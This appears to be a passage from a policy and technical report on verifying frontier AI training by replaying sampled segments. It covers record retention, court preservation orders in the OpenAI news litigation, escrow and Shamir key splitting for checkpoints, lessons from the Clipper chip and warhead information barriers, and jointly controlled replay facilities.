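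On November 14, OpenAI's engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of two dedicated virtual machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure or file names. In a letter to the court quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, the plaintiffs wrote that without these, they could not use the recovered files to determine where OpenAI had used their articles. They had to repeat a week's work. They also wrote that they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional.

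OpenAI gave a different account, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*. It said the plaintiffs had asked for a change to the machine, and that making this change removed folders and file names from a drive meant for temporary storage. It also said no files were permanently lost. The parties then argued over whether OpenAI had deleted evidence or merely reformatted it, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024).

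The erasure destroyed the organization of the inspectors' own findings, which they had stored on the developer's machine, but did not affect the training data. A replay inspector who stored measurements and logs there would face the same risk. If the plaintiffs had kept a list of file names and hashes elsewhere, they could have matched each intact recovered file to its old name.

An accident can also look worse as a dispute goes on. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalize OpenAI for obstruction and again mentioned the erasure among the difficulties of working on OpenAI's machines. But their main charges were that OpenAI hid its ability to search its data and deleted chat logs it should have kept. OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026).

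### How long the developer must keep the files

The retention period is how long the developer must be able to open its commitments. The developer wants it to be short because an archive costs money and could be stolen, while the inspector wants it to be long because a tip may arrive late and methods of analysis improve. Cankaya argues that better methods can also deter cheating, because if inspectors can return to old records with newer software, a cheater has to guess today what that software will be able to find.

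Storage is not the main obstacle. One copy of the checkpoints in the example costs $126,000 in drives, which the developer would have to replace every few years. Keeping only every tenth checkpoint and recomputing the others when challenged would reduce the cost of the drives to about $13,000. But a single unlucky draw could require recomputing nine segments, at a cost of $180,000, which is more than the savings. Recomputing is therefore a poor substitute for storage, though it is useful after an accident.

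A long retention period also has to account for hardware, because the chips used for a run may be out of service a few years later. Cankaya argues that a replay does not need identical hardware if the developer has recorded the order in which the original chips added their numbers, because software can imitate the rounding. The existing program for this is an unoptimized proof of concept for inference, not training. The files also have to remain usable. The News Plaintiffs complain that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of chat logs, which made them unsearchable and, for the plaintiffs' purposes, little better than deleted. A retention rule should therefore specify the form in which the developer must produce a file, and how quickly.

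No public rule sets a retention period for training records, so developers decide how long to keep them, subject to the courts. OpenAI (2025) told a court that it had removed two datasets, Books1 and Books2, in July 2022, more than a year before the Times sued. If no copy survives, nobody can replay a training segment that used them.

Courts can also order a company to keep data that it has promised, or is legally required, to delete. In January 2025, the magistrate judge in the OpenAI litigation refused to make the company keep all its ChatGPT logs. On May 13, the judge's *Order* (Wang, 2025) instead required OpenAI to preserve and separate all chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete.

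OpenAI had argued that the deleted conversations would add nothing because it still held tens of billions of others. Wang replied in a further *Order* (2025) that a user who had found a way around the Times's paywall might hear of the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete the evidence. The deleted logs could then differ from the others in the respect that mattered. The district judge agreed that this was a "permissible inference", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports. Similarly, the checkpoints that survive are a fair sample of the training only if the losses are unrelated to what the files contain.

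OpenAI (2025) objected that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users. The parties eventually compromised in the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The general duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

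The plaintiffs eventually received a sample of 20 million conversations, but not exactly the ones they had selected. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had since deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In a replay scheme, substitutions like these would invalidate the sample, so the developer must not choose the replacement for a missing segment.

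Privacy law would be an even bigger problem for training data than for chat logs. If a developer deletes one person's document from a data shard, the whole shard no longer matches its hash. If the developer has committed to each document separately, only the deleted document fails verification, but the inspector still can't exactly replay the training step that used it. An agreement on replay would have to settle whether the duty to delete or the duty to preserve comes first, and national law would have to follow it, because otherwise developers would have a lawful reason to delete evidence.

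### A reserve copy for disputes

Preservation orders create a problem for the inspection copy too. If a replay fails and the developer disputes the result, both sides will want to keep the files until they settle the dispute. The inspection copy would then survive for months in the cases where relations between them are worst.

Older inspection systems deal with this by dividing the sample. In anti-doping, the athlete pours a urine sample into two bottles, A and B, under an official's instructions. The laboratory tests A and keeps B sealed. If A is positive, the athlete can demand a test of B, and if B does not confirm the result, the case fails. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an inspected state the right to keep part of every sample or take a duplicate, and requires at least two laboratories to analyze any sample that leaves the site. In both systems, the result can still be checked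 after the first laboratory uses up its portion.

Replaying a training run does not use up the files, whereas testing urine uses up the sample, and a matching hash shows that the reserve copy is identical to the one the inspector used. The developer's original can therefore serve as the reserve, like the B sample in a doping test. The parties can destroy the inspection copy as soon as the replay ends. If there is a dispute, the developer produces the same files again for a second replay on different machines.

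The obvious flaw is that the developer has every reason to lose the original after a failed replay. To guard against this, the parties could copy the challenged segment's 28 TB to a separate set of drives before the replay, seal the set and leave it at the developer's site. This would take 14 drives and cost about $1,300. The rules could also state that the first result stands if this reserve copy disappears while the developer holds it, so the developer would gain nothing by losing it. Automatic failure seems clearly right in this case, because the drives are few, the period is short and the developer knows exactly which files matter.

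The inspector would still need to keep the hash of the replayed end checkpoint, the measured gap between that checkpoint and the recorded one, and the replay settings. These take up a few kilobytes. The inspector can delete the replayed checkpoint itself, since a second replay would reproduce it, at least approximately.

### What governments and evaluators receive in 2026

In current practice, the developer keeps the files and gives outsiders access to a model or to selected data. This is closer to developer custody than to any alternative, but developers mostly haven't made the commitments that would go with it.

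In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The order behind it asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before public release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). A preview could in principle be anything from a login to a copy of the weights. The text of the framework might settle this, but the White House has not published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration also declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

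Testing a model's hacking ability requires only a way to send it tasks and read its answers, not its weights, intermediate checkpoints or training data. Even extensive early access for such tests would therefore not let a government replay any of the training.

Private evaluators sometimes see more of a company's internal work. METR, an independent evaluator, used internal data from Anthropic for its November 2026 assessment of how fast the company's research was accelerating. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

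A discussion draft in Congress called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, the publication Transformer reported in December 2026. Evaluators on site could attend a replay without any file leaving the building. They would still depend on the developer to have kept the files, unless the law also required the developer to make commitments during training and to keep the files needed to open them for a set period.

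## Depositing the files or their keys with an escrow agent

An escrow agent releases what it holds only on agreed conditions, as when house buyers leave the purchase money with one until the sale goes through. In a replay scheme, the developer would send the agent its checkpoints and data shards during training, and the agent would release the files for a segment once the random draw selected it. The inspection could then go ahead even if the developer lost or withheld its own copy. However, the agent's copy would give thieves an extra target that they would not have if only the developer held the files.

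Few people have proposed escrow for AI training files, and no known published plan names an agent for frontier weights and sets out its release rules. The closest proposal is Scher and Thiergart's version of partial re-running, in which the data center's operator gives the entire training transcript to a "mutually trusted data center", which checks it. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a public trust that would hold training data, license it to commercial developers for a share of revenue, and check that the developers trained on nothing else. But the trust would hold no weights, and a rival state would not consider it neutral because it would be a national body. In *OVIG*, an outside committee does the replays, but the company that trained the model keeps the checkpoints.

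*Proof of retention*, a 2026 post about preserving retired models, argues against escrow. It recommends that developers regularly publish a short proof that they still have a file, and calls this "strictly safer than escrow, because no new copies are ever created". This is true of theft, but as with other possession checks, a developer who has passed every one can still delete a file the day after it is drawn for inspection. Escrow is therefore worth its risks only if the inspector expects the developer to lose or withhold files when they matter.

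### Three kinds of deposit

| Deposit | Who can read the files | Who can block an inspection | What a thief gets from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable files | The agent | The agent | The model and the data |
| Encrypted files, developer keeps the key | Only the developer | The developer or the agent | Nothing usable without the developer's key |
| Encrypted files, key split among trustees | The developer, or enough trustees acting together | The agent, or enough trustees refusing together | Nothing usable without enough of the trustees' shares |

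Depositing readable files suits the inspector best, because the agent can hash every file on arrival, compare the hashes with the developer's commitments, and replay a segment of the training run as a test. It is the worst arrangement for the developer, because one burglary or one bribed administrator can expose all the files.

If the developer encrypts the files and keeps the key, someone who breaks into the agent's site can't use the files. The agent's copy also survives a disk failure at the developer's site. But the developer can claim to have lost the key, which has the same effect as losing the files. This claim is less credible than a claim of disk failure, because a 32-byte key fits on a slip of paper and is easy to back up. Failing the developer automatically for a lost key would therefore be easier to justify than failing it for a lost checkpoint.

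Splitting the key among trustees takes away the developer's veto over access. The developer encrypts the files, sends them to one or more storage sites, and gives each trustee a share of the key. The storage sites can't read the files, and neither can any trustee alone. Someone other than the developer must hold a copy of the encrypted files, because the trustees' key is useless if the developer loses the only copy.

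The developer can use a separate key for each checkpoint and for each segment's data. A single key would be careless, because one inspection would open the whole archive. In the trillion-weight example, there would be about 400 separate keys, taking up 13 kilobytes in total. To release one segment, the trustees rebuild three keys (for the starting checkpoint, the end checkpoint and the data), and the rest of the archive stays encrypted.

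Moving the files is slower. A 14 TB checkpoint takes about three hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, and all 200 take 26 days. A developer that limits its outgoing traffic to make theft harder would have to make an exception for the deposit or send drives by courier.

### How to split a key

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes the standard way to split a key among n trustees. Any k of them can rebuild the key, while k − 1 of them together learn nothing about it. Cutting the key into pieces would instead give each trustee part of it and leave less to guess. In the simplest case, k = 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each trustee holds a different point on the line. Two points determine the line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one trustee alone can't work out the height.

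Suppose that the secret is 5 and that any two of three trustees should be able to recover it:

1. The developer picks a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of trustees, here 17. All sums wrap around at 17, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 21 becomes 4.
2. It picks a random slope, here 8. The line is q(x) = 5 + 8x.
3. It calculates one point per trustee. q(1) is 13, q(2) is 21 and becomes 4, and q(3) is 29 and becomes 12. The trustees receive 13, 4 and 12.
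4. To recover the secret, trustees 1 and 2 combine their shares. From 13 to 4 is a change of −9, which becomes 8 when 17 is added. This is the slope, and one step back from 13 gives 13 − 8 = 5.

The second trustee knows only that q(2) is 4. A secret of 0 would fit this share if the slope were 2, a secret of 5 if it were 8, and a secret of 6 if it were 16. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and because the developer picked the slope at random, all 17 remain equally likely. No amount of computing power can help the trustee narrow them down, which is a stronger guarantee than a hash function gives. For a real 256-bit key, the developer uses a much larger prime. To require three trustees, the developer replaces the line with a parabola, and to require k trustees, with a polynomial of degree k − 1.

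Each share is as large as the secret, so splitting the checkpoints among three trustees would take 8.4 PB, while splitting the keys takes 13 kilobytes per trustee.

Shamir also describes a way to renew the shares. The developer draws a new line through the same secret and hands out new points. Shares from different lines don't combine, so a thief who steals one share this year and another in three years can't use them to recover the secret. Renewal is useful when the retention period is long, but only if the trustees destroy their old shares.

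The key is most vulnerable during recovery, because whoever combines the shares has the whole key. In Shamir's example, three executives insert their cards into a company's check-signing machine, which rebuilds the signing key, uses it and then destroys it. In a replay scheme, a similar machine would have to be inside the replay site, where both sides can watch it.

### How many trustees, and how many must agree

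Suppose each trustee independently has a 5 percent chance of failing, by losing a share, closing down or refusing to cooperate. If all three of three trustees are needed, the key is unavailable with probability

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 percent

If any two of three are enough, the key is unavailable only when at least two fail:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7 percent

The same arithmetic applies to corruption. If each trustee has a 5 percent chance of passing its share to a thief, a 3-of-3 key leaks only if all three do, and the probability of that is 0.05³, or about 0.01 percent. The probability for a 2-of-3 key is 0.7 percent, 58 times higher.

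| Trustees needed | Key unavailable | Key leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 (each has the full key) | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |

With a fixed number of trustees, requiring fewer of them to reconstruct the key improves protection against loss but weakens protection against theft. Adding trustees improves both, and 3-of-5 is better than 2-of-3 in each column. The 5 percent figure is only an illustration, and assuming independence is optimistic because trustees may buy the same storage device or answer to the same government. If there is also a 1 percent chance that a single event disables all of them, a 2-of-3 key is unavailable 1.7 percent of the time, and adding trustees cannot bring this below 1 percent.

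The 3-of-3 arrangement is also easier to sabotage. A developer who wants to stop an inspection needs only one trustee to claim that a share was lost by accident. With 2-of-3, two trustees would have to make that claim, which would look much more suspicious.

An accident of this kind spoiled the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic association for cryptographers. Its voting system, Helios, encrypts the ballots, and three trustees from the election committee each held part of the decryption key. The system required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude, according to the IACR's announcement, which Gutmann (2025) reproduces in *When your security is too secure*. One trustee "irretrievably lost" his part. heise online's *WTF* reports that a month of voting was wasted. The IACR annulled the election and decided to repeat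 it with a key that needs only two of the three parts, as Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*.

As readers of Schneier's blog pointed out, the new rule lets any two trustees collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. A 3-of-5 key would have kept that protection and survived two lost shares. One election is too little evidence to estimate how often trustees fail, but it does show that experts in cryptography can lose a key.

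The IACR could hold its vote again. Likewise, a developer that still has its files can make a new deposit, and comparing the hashes will show whether the files are the same. But inspectors would turn to the deposit when the developer no longer has the files or refuses to produce them.

Cryptocurrency owners face a similar trade-off between the risk of losing a key and the risk of exposing it. Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), in *SoK*, compared 77 systems for recovering lost keys and access, and found that measures that make recovery more reliable also create new opportunities for abuse. Some of those systems restore access by moving the assets to a new key, which makes the old key useless. A model developer can encrypt the deposit again under a new key, but this doesn't disable any checkpoint that someone has already decrypted.

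### Source-code escrow and the testing of deposits

Software companies have used escrow for decades. A business that depends on a program usually receives only the executable version, which it can run but not easily repair. The vendor therefore deposits the source code with an agent, who releases it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. The deposit may turn out to be incomplete or out of date when the customer needs it, so agents offer tests, ranging from checking the file list to building the program from the deposited code.

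The certification of voting machines in the United States is a public example of the stricter kind of test. The federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC) requires an accredited laboratory to obtain the manufacturer's source code and review it. The laboratory then gets commercial components, such as the operating system, from trusted outside sources, checks their hashes, and does the build itself. *Election Code Voting Systems* (2023) lists what the laboratory must then deliver to the EAC's repository: the source code and its file signatures, a detailed description of the build environment, the executable code and the documentation. The EAC's *Testing & Certification Program Manual, Version 2.0* requires both the build and the deposit for certification.

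This list is much like a training record. A checkpoint is of little use for replay without the code, seeds and data order, just as source code is of little use without the right compiler and settings. Replaying a segment from the deposited files alone would serve the same purpose as a test build, and in the running example it costs about $20,000. The EAC's rule also gives manufacturers a reason to make the deposit, because they get no certificate without it. A regulator could similarly refuse to approve a model until the deposit has passed its replay test.

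An encrypted deposit is harder to test, because a file of random numbers looks exactly like an encrypted checkpoint, and a false key share looks like a genuine one. The trustees would have to rebuild the keys for some randomly chosen segments, decrypt the files and compare their hashes with the commitments. As with replay, 27 tests would usually expose a deposit in which a tenth of the segments were unusable. Decrypting and hashing require no AI chips, so the main drawback is the risk of having readable copies of 27 segments at the test site, even if only one at a time.

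The analogy with source-code escrow fails in several respects. A customer with access to the source code is usually a business partner of the vendor, while the inspector may work for a rival state. Source code is normally released once, after the vendor has failed and has little left to protect, but replay requires a release at every inspection, while the developer is still competing. Stolen weights are also more dangerous than stolen source code, because they are ready to run on suitable chips, whereas someone who steals source code must still build a product and find customers for it. The EAC's laboratories can read the code they test because a single government accredits them and the manufacturers accept its authority.

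### The Clipper chip and the 1997 report on key recovery

In April 1993, the US government announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let the police decrypt them with legal authorization. Denning and Smid describe the system in detail in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994). Smid managed the program and Denning was an outside reviewer. They state that they do not assess how well the safeguards worked.

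Every chip had its own key, which a computer split into two halves when the chip was programmed. The computer generated the first half at random and combined it with the key, bit by bit as in the coin-flip protocol, to get the second. This was a 2-of-2 scheme, since both halves were needed to recover the key. The National Institute of Standards and Technology held one half and the Treasury Department held the other. The computer also encrypted both halves with another key that both agencies had helped create, so neither agency could read even its own half.

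To guard against loss, officers carried four floppy-disk copies of each half back to their agency in numbered, tamper-detecting packages and put two in the main store and two in a backup. Every safe had two locks, and no officer could open both. To obtain a key, the police had to certify that they had authority for a wiretap, and a government attorney had to confirm it. The police also had to erase the key when the wiretap ended and send each agency a confirmation, which did not prove that nobody had kept a copy. By the time Denning and Smid wrote, the agencies had released no operational keys.

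The system also had a weakness like that of an untested deposit. Each encrypted message carried a field from which the police could recover the message's key, and a 16-bit checksum protected the field against tampering. But a field could pass the checksum without letting the police recover the key. Working with an early prototype meant for applications such as email, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a sender could try made-up fields until one passed, which took about 42 minutes. The receiving device would then accept the message, but the police could not have read it.

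Clipper failed commercially. According to the Crypto Museum, only one product, a telephone encryptor from AT&T, ever used the chip. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four usual explanations for the end of the policy: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, legal challenges, disagreement within the government, and the industry's fear of losing sales abroad.

Eleven cryptographers and security experts responded to the government's later proposals with *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They argued that any such system adds a path to the data that its owner does not control, and collects keys in places that attract thieves. Splitting the keys reduces the risk, but at least doubles the agents' costs and does not remove the underlying problem. An agent must also protect the keys for years, during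 which it might relax its security, go bankrupt or be bought by a competitor. Government agencies with access might use it to help their own country's companies, which is close to Cankaya's worst case for replay.

Much of the report's argument concerns the scale, speed and secrecy of government access, and it applies only weakly to replay. The US government wanted access to the communications of millions of people within two hours of a request, at any time of day and without the owner's knowledge. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might have made requests. A replay scheme would cover a handful of developers and inspectors, who could take days over each release. The developer would also know about every opening and could attend it. Abelson and colleagues describe the owner's vigilance as the first line of defense against misuse, and they accept that recovering the keys to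 stored data can be useful to the owner.

The objection about attractive targets is more serious for replay than it was for Clipper. A stolen Clipper key exposed the calls of one device, and only to someone who had also tapped the line, whereas a thief who has the encrypted file and key for a single late checkpoint has a working model. Storing encrypted files at several sites makes them easier to steal, so the security of the deposit depends almost entirely on the trustees.

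### Finding a neutral agent

A trustee has to obey the law of the country where it works. China's planned identity system for AI agents shows how this limits the protection from dividing information between two bodies. He, Shan and colleagues, whose institutions helped to build the system, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026). The Ministry of Public Security knows who a verified person is, and another government body, the State Information Center, knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, so neither can identify an agent's owner alone. He, Shan and colleagues concede that a state able to compel both can identify the owner, and that a cryptographically split key has the same limit when all its holders are in one jurisdiction. They argue that compelling two agencies at least leaves a record in each, though this would reassure a foreign developer only if someone outside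 the government could see the records.

If a key is split k-of-n among trustees, a state that controls k of them can read the files, and one that controls n − k + 1 can block their release. No state should therefore have more trustees than the smaller of k − 1 and n − k. This limit is one trustee per state for a 2-of-3 key and two for a 3-of-5 key. For a 3-of-3 key it is zero, because any state with a trustee could block every inspection. States that share intelligence closely should count as one, which makes it much harder to find three acceptable hosts.

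More commonly, a court could compel an escrow agent to hand over a deposit or keep it. The plaintiffs who sued OpenAI would have had good reason to demand its training data from an escrow agent if one had held a copy, and a preservation order could stop an agent from destroying a deposit on schedule. An agent that holds only encrypted files has nothing readable to hand over, and a trustee abroad may be out of the court's reach. An international organization can negotiate immunity from its host state's courts, as treaty bodies commonly do, but that does not protect it from the host's spies.

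The parties probably can't fully settle liability for a leak. A leading model may be worth far more than the escrow agent, so the agent's promise to compensate the developer would be worth little without insurance. The developer would also struggle to show where a leak came from, since every decrypted copy is identical. Abelson and colleagues doubted that holding keys would be a viable business, given the high risk and liability. An agent that pays nothing for a leak has less reason to be careful, so the parties would have to rely on guards, audits and split keys instead of damages.

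Whoever pays the agent gains some influence over it. Voting machine manufacturers pay the laboratories that test their machines, and the EAC tries to keep the laboratories honest through accreditation. Rival states could split the cost equally, but either could then threaten to stop paying. The cost depends partly on the staff the agent needs. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. An agent that only stores encrypted files and key shares can manage with security staff, but one that tests deposits by replaying them would compete with those companies for engineers.

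Past treaties give some idea of whether states would accept a third party at all. At a research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of arms control agreements, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015:

| Type of treaty | Share using inspectors from an institution |
|---|---|
| Bilateral | 4.9% |
| Multilateral | 47.4% |

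In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference from multilateral treaties mainly to the number of parties, since a hundred states cannot organize mutual inspections the way two can. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, modeled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

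These figures support using a third party for a broad treaty and count against using one for an agreement between, say, the United States and China. They are only indirect evidence, because they describe who carried out inspections, and an inspector who watches trucks leave a missile factory does not hold the missile designs. An escrow agent would hold something much closer to those designs, so states might be even less willing to accept one than the table suggests. But a trustee with a single share of a key holds nothing usable by itself, so states might accept one more readily than a full inspectorate.

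Two rivals who reject every third party could split the key between themselves. But if opening the files takes both shares, the developer's side can block any inspection by withholding its share, and if either share is enough, the inspector can read the whole deposit at will. A compromise would be a 2-of-3 key, where each side holds one share, an outsider holds the third, and any two shares open the files. The inspector and the outsider could then open them over the developer's objection, so the developer's state would still have to trust the outsider not to side with its rival.

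## Replay in a facility that both sides control

At a joint facility, the developer and the inspector must both agree before any person, device or file enters or leaves. The developer brings in the files for one inspection, the machines replay the segment, and nothing should remain there afterwards.

A joint facility is meant to run the inspector's check on the developer's files without letting the inspector copy the files or the developer fake the result. The files may come from the developer's archive or from an escrow deposit. Unlike an escrow agent, the facility stores nothing, so it can't help if the developer has lost a checkpoint.

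### An isolated cluster without disks

The procedure that most later proposals build on comes from Shavit, who calls the site a trusted cluster. It assumes that the chips used for training have logged snapshots. At random moments, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the weights in its memory to the developer's storage and records a hash of the copy for the inspector. The replay then runs as follows:

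1. The inspector looks at the hashes of the training record, along with basic facts such as how far the weights moved between checkpoints, and picks segments.
2. The inspector gives the cluster the hashes for those segments, and the developer gives it the files.
3. The cluster checks the files against the hashes and replays the segment.
4. It compares the relevant part of the resulting weights with the chip's snapshot, within a tolerance.
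5. It outputs "passed" or "failed", and a failure leads to an investigation.

The snapshot makes this check stricter than a comparison with the developer's own end checkpoint, because a developer who committed to records of a fictional run would still have to explain what the chip logged. The logging software is only a proposal, but a facility could run the other four steps without it.

The inspector has to trust the cluster's arithmetic, while the developer has to trust that the data stay inside. Shavit therefore wants a cluster with no connection to the outside world and no persistent storage, meaning disks or other memory that keeps its content when the power is off. This seems feasible even for the trillion-weight model. The 430 chips that replay a segment in a day would fill 54 servers of eight chips each. Such servers often have 2 TB of ordinary memory, which makes 108 TB in total,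 and the segment's files take up 28 TB. The drawback is that a crash loses all progress, so the replay has to start again. (Whether switching off the power erases everything is a separate problem.)

While the files are loaded, the same cluster can also check whether the training followed the rules, for example by testing the finished model or searching a random sample of the data for forbidden material. An inspector would learn more from a detailed test score than from a pass or fail, so the parties would have to agree on every output in advance.

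Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of AI chip, because different chips round differently. Keeping these clusters compatible with the developers' machines could be hard. The clusters would need less hardware if the developer did more of the work. The inspector could ask for extra states between two checkpoints. The developer would recompute them in its own data center, and the cluster would only check that they are consistent with each other. Nobody has shown that a developer could not forge these states.

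### Estimates of feasibility and time

Scher and Thiergart rate the partial re-running of training as medium feasibility and expect it to take one to five years to develop. They rate keeping the training record as high feasibility and expect that to take less than a year. The hard part is therefore where to replay the record. They think a trusted data center might need new AI hardware or very strict security, because a government could come to consider model weights and code as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. They also point out that access can make up for missing technology. For instance, inspectors could live at the site and have little contact with their own country.

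Baker and colleagues list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the unsolved infrastructure problems. They expect states to be able to get around the technical parts of a verification system until there is substantial progress on such problems.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the most detailed treatment. They propose a "neutral mutually verified data center" that would belong to a neutral institution. Both sides would inspect and monitor its building, hardware and staff, and the facility would delete the developer's files after the checks. They call the success or failure of this facility "a major crux for the future of AI verification". They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-center computing today, but that states could do so after five years of serious effort. Construction of a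 neutral data center could start at once, although its main security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

All of these figures are researchers' judgments, since nobody has a working facility to measure. The researchers also assume that someone is doing the work, but two years after Scher and Thiergart published their range, no government has publicly announced such a facility.

Harack and colleagues also consider letting people examine the files, which could help when an automated check gives an unclear result. Nobody can wipe a person's memory, so an assessor would work inside the facility and send out only one bit per judgment, perhaps with a flag that both sides can see from a distance. Afterwards the assessor might be banned from working for a government or an AI company for some years or, in the extreme case, have to live in isolation. Harack and colleagues consider isolation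 unworkable in most situations.

One proposal would let each side wipe or destroy the facility's memory at any moment, in case of a raid. This protects the developer's secrets, but it also lets the developer stop a replay that it expects to fail, so the proposal needs an additional rule. The parties could agree that a wipe before the verdict means repeating the replay from a sealed reserve copy, and that a second wipe by the developer counts as a failure.

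### No computer that both sides trust

These proposals need hardware that both the developer and the inspector trust, and rival states may have none. The inspecting state could fear that a chip made in the developer's country will report false results when it receives a secret signal, while the developer could fear that a chip made in the inspector's country will secretly keep a copy of the weights. Examining the chips would not rule out either problem. Cankaya cites researchers who built a hidden weakness into a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon, which left its circuits and layout unchanged. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and that the techniques that might help would destroy it.

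Arms control researchers have worked on a smaller version of this problem for decades. An inspector can confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine by measuring its gamma rays, but a detailed measurement also reveals secrets of its design. Researchers have proposed using an information barrier, an instrument that takes the full measurement, analyzes it internally and shows only a green or red light. The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, compares a compressed gamma-ray spectrum with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead of the same type. CIVET, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, analyzes the measurement with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. States have built and demonstrated several such instruments, but no treaty has relied on one.

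The template contains classified information, so the inspectors can't take it home, but if the host keeps it alone, the host could swap it. The usual proposal is joint custody, in which the template stays in the host's country in a container that carries both sides' seals and is opened only when both are present. A checkpoint needs less protection against a swap, because the inspector already has its hash. Joint custody would still protect it against loss, which is the reason for sealing a reserve copy before a replay.

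Inspectors also need evidence that the template came from a real warhead. They could take it from a warhead picked at random from the missiles on duty, since a state is unlikely to rely on fakes for its own defense. Checkpoints offer no similar assurance, and the closest equivalents are commitments and chip snapshots made during training, before the developer knows what an inspector will choose.

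Warhead specialists use "certification" to mean satisfying the host that the measuring instrument leaks no secrets, and "authentication" to mean satisfying the inspector that its readings are accurate. Each side would like to examine the instrument last and in private, but then the other could no longer trust it. A common solution is to build several identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take others home to dismantle. The host keeps the copy that measured the warhead, because it might still contain secrets.

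Random choice is less useful for AI chips, because a laboratory that takes one apart might still miss the flaw. The other approach is to make the electronics so simple that they leave little room to hide anything. Physicists at Princeton University built an information barrier around a type of processor from 1975, designed long before anyone would have thought of sabotaging warhead inspections. It runs at about a million cycles per second, while a modern AI chip performs around a thousand trillion operations per second. The old processor can handle a gamma-ray spectrum, but a training segment is too large for it. Cankaya concludes from three decades of such work that the field should largely give up on building an AI chip that two rivals both trust.

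### Three clusters and a vote

Cankaya proposes instead that each side trust only its own machines. The replay room contains at least three small clusters, with hardware and software from different suppliers. The developer, the inspector and a third party each trust a different cluster. All the clusters are in the developer's data center, and each is isolated from the outside world.

The developer feeds in the files the inspector has challenged, and passive splitters send the same light signal to every cluster. A simple splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope. Each cluster checks the hashes and replays the segment on its own. A verdict leaves the room only if all the clusters agree, and it passes through equipment that removes signals hidden in its timing or in the light itself. If the inspector's cluster tried to send out a piece of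 the weights, or the developer's cluster falsely reported a pass, the clusters' outputs would differ and nothing would leave the room.

Some parties can't build a fast AI cluster from chips they trust, so Cankaya lets each side pair a small, simple computer that it trusts with fast chips that it doesn't. The trusted computer gives the fast chips the starting weights and the data but withholds the expected result, so a rigged chip can't just return that result without computing it. This protects the calculation, but the untrusted chips still read the weights, as does the inspector's entire cluster. The developer therefore depends on the room's walls to keep the weights in.

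Because all the clusters must agree, the inspector's cluster can leak one bit per replay by choosing whether to disagree. Cankaya's limit on such faults reduces the total leak. If the room replays 27 segments and the inspector's cluster may fail in at most two, it can produce 1 + 27 + 351 = 379 patterns of failure, which can convey almost nine bits. An honest cluster that fails in 1 percent of replays would exceed this limit, and be falsely accused, with a probability of 0.2 percent. Allowing only one failure reduces the leak to less than five bits but raises the risk of a false accusation to 3 percent. Nine bits are too few to steal weights, but Cankaya warns that even single-digit numbers of bits could matter when the machines handle such sensitive data.

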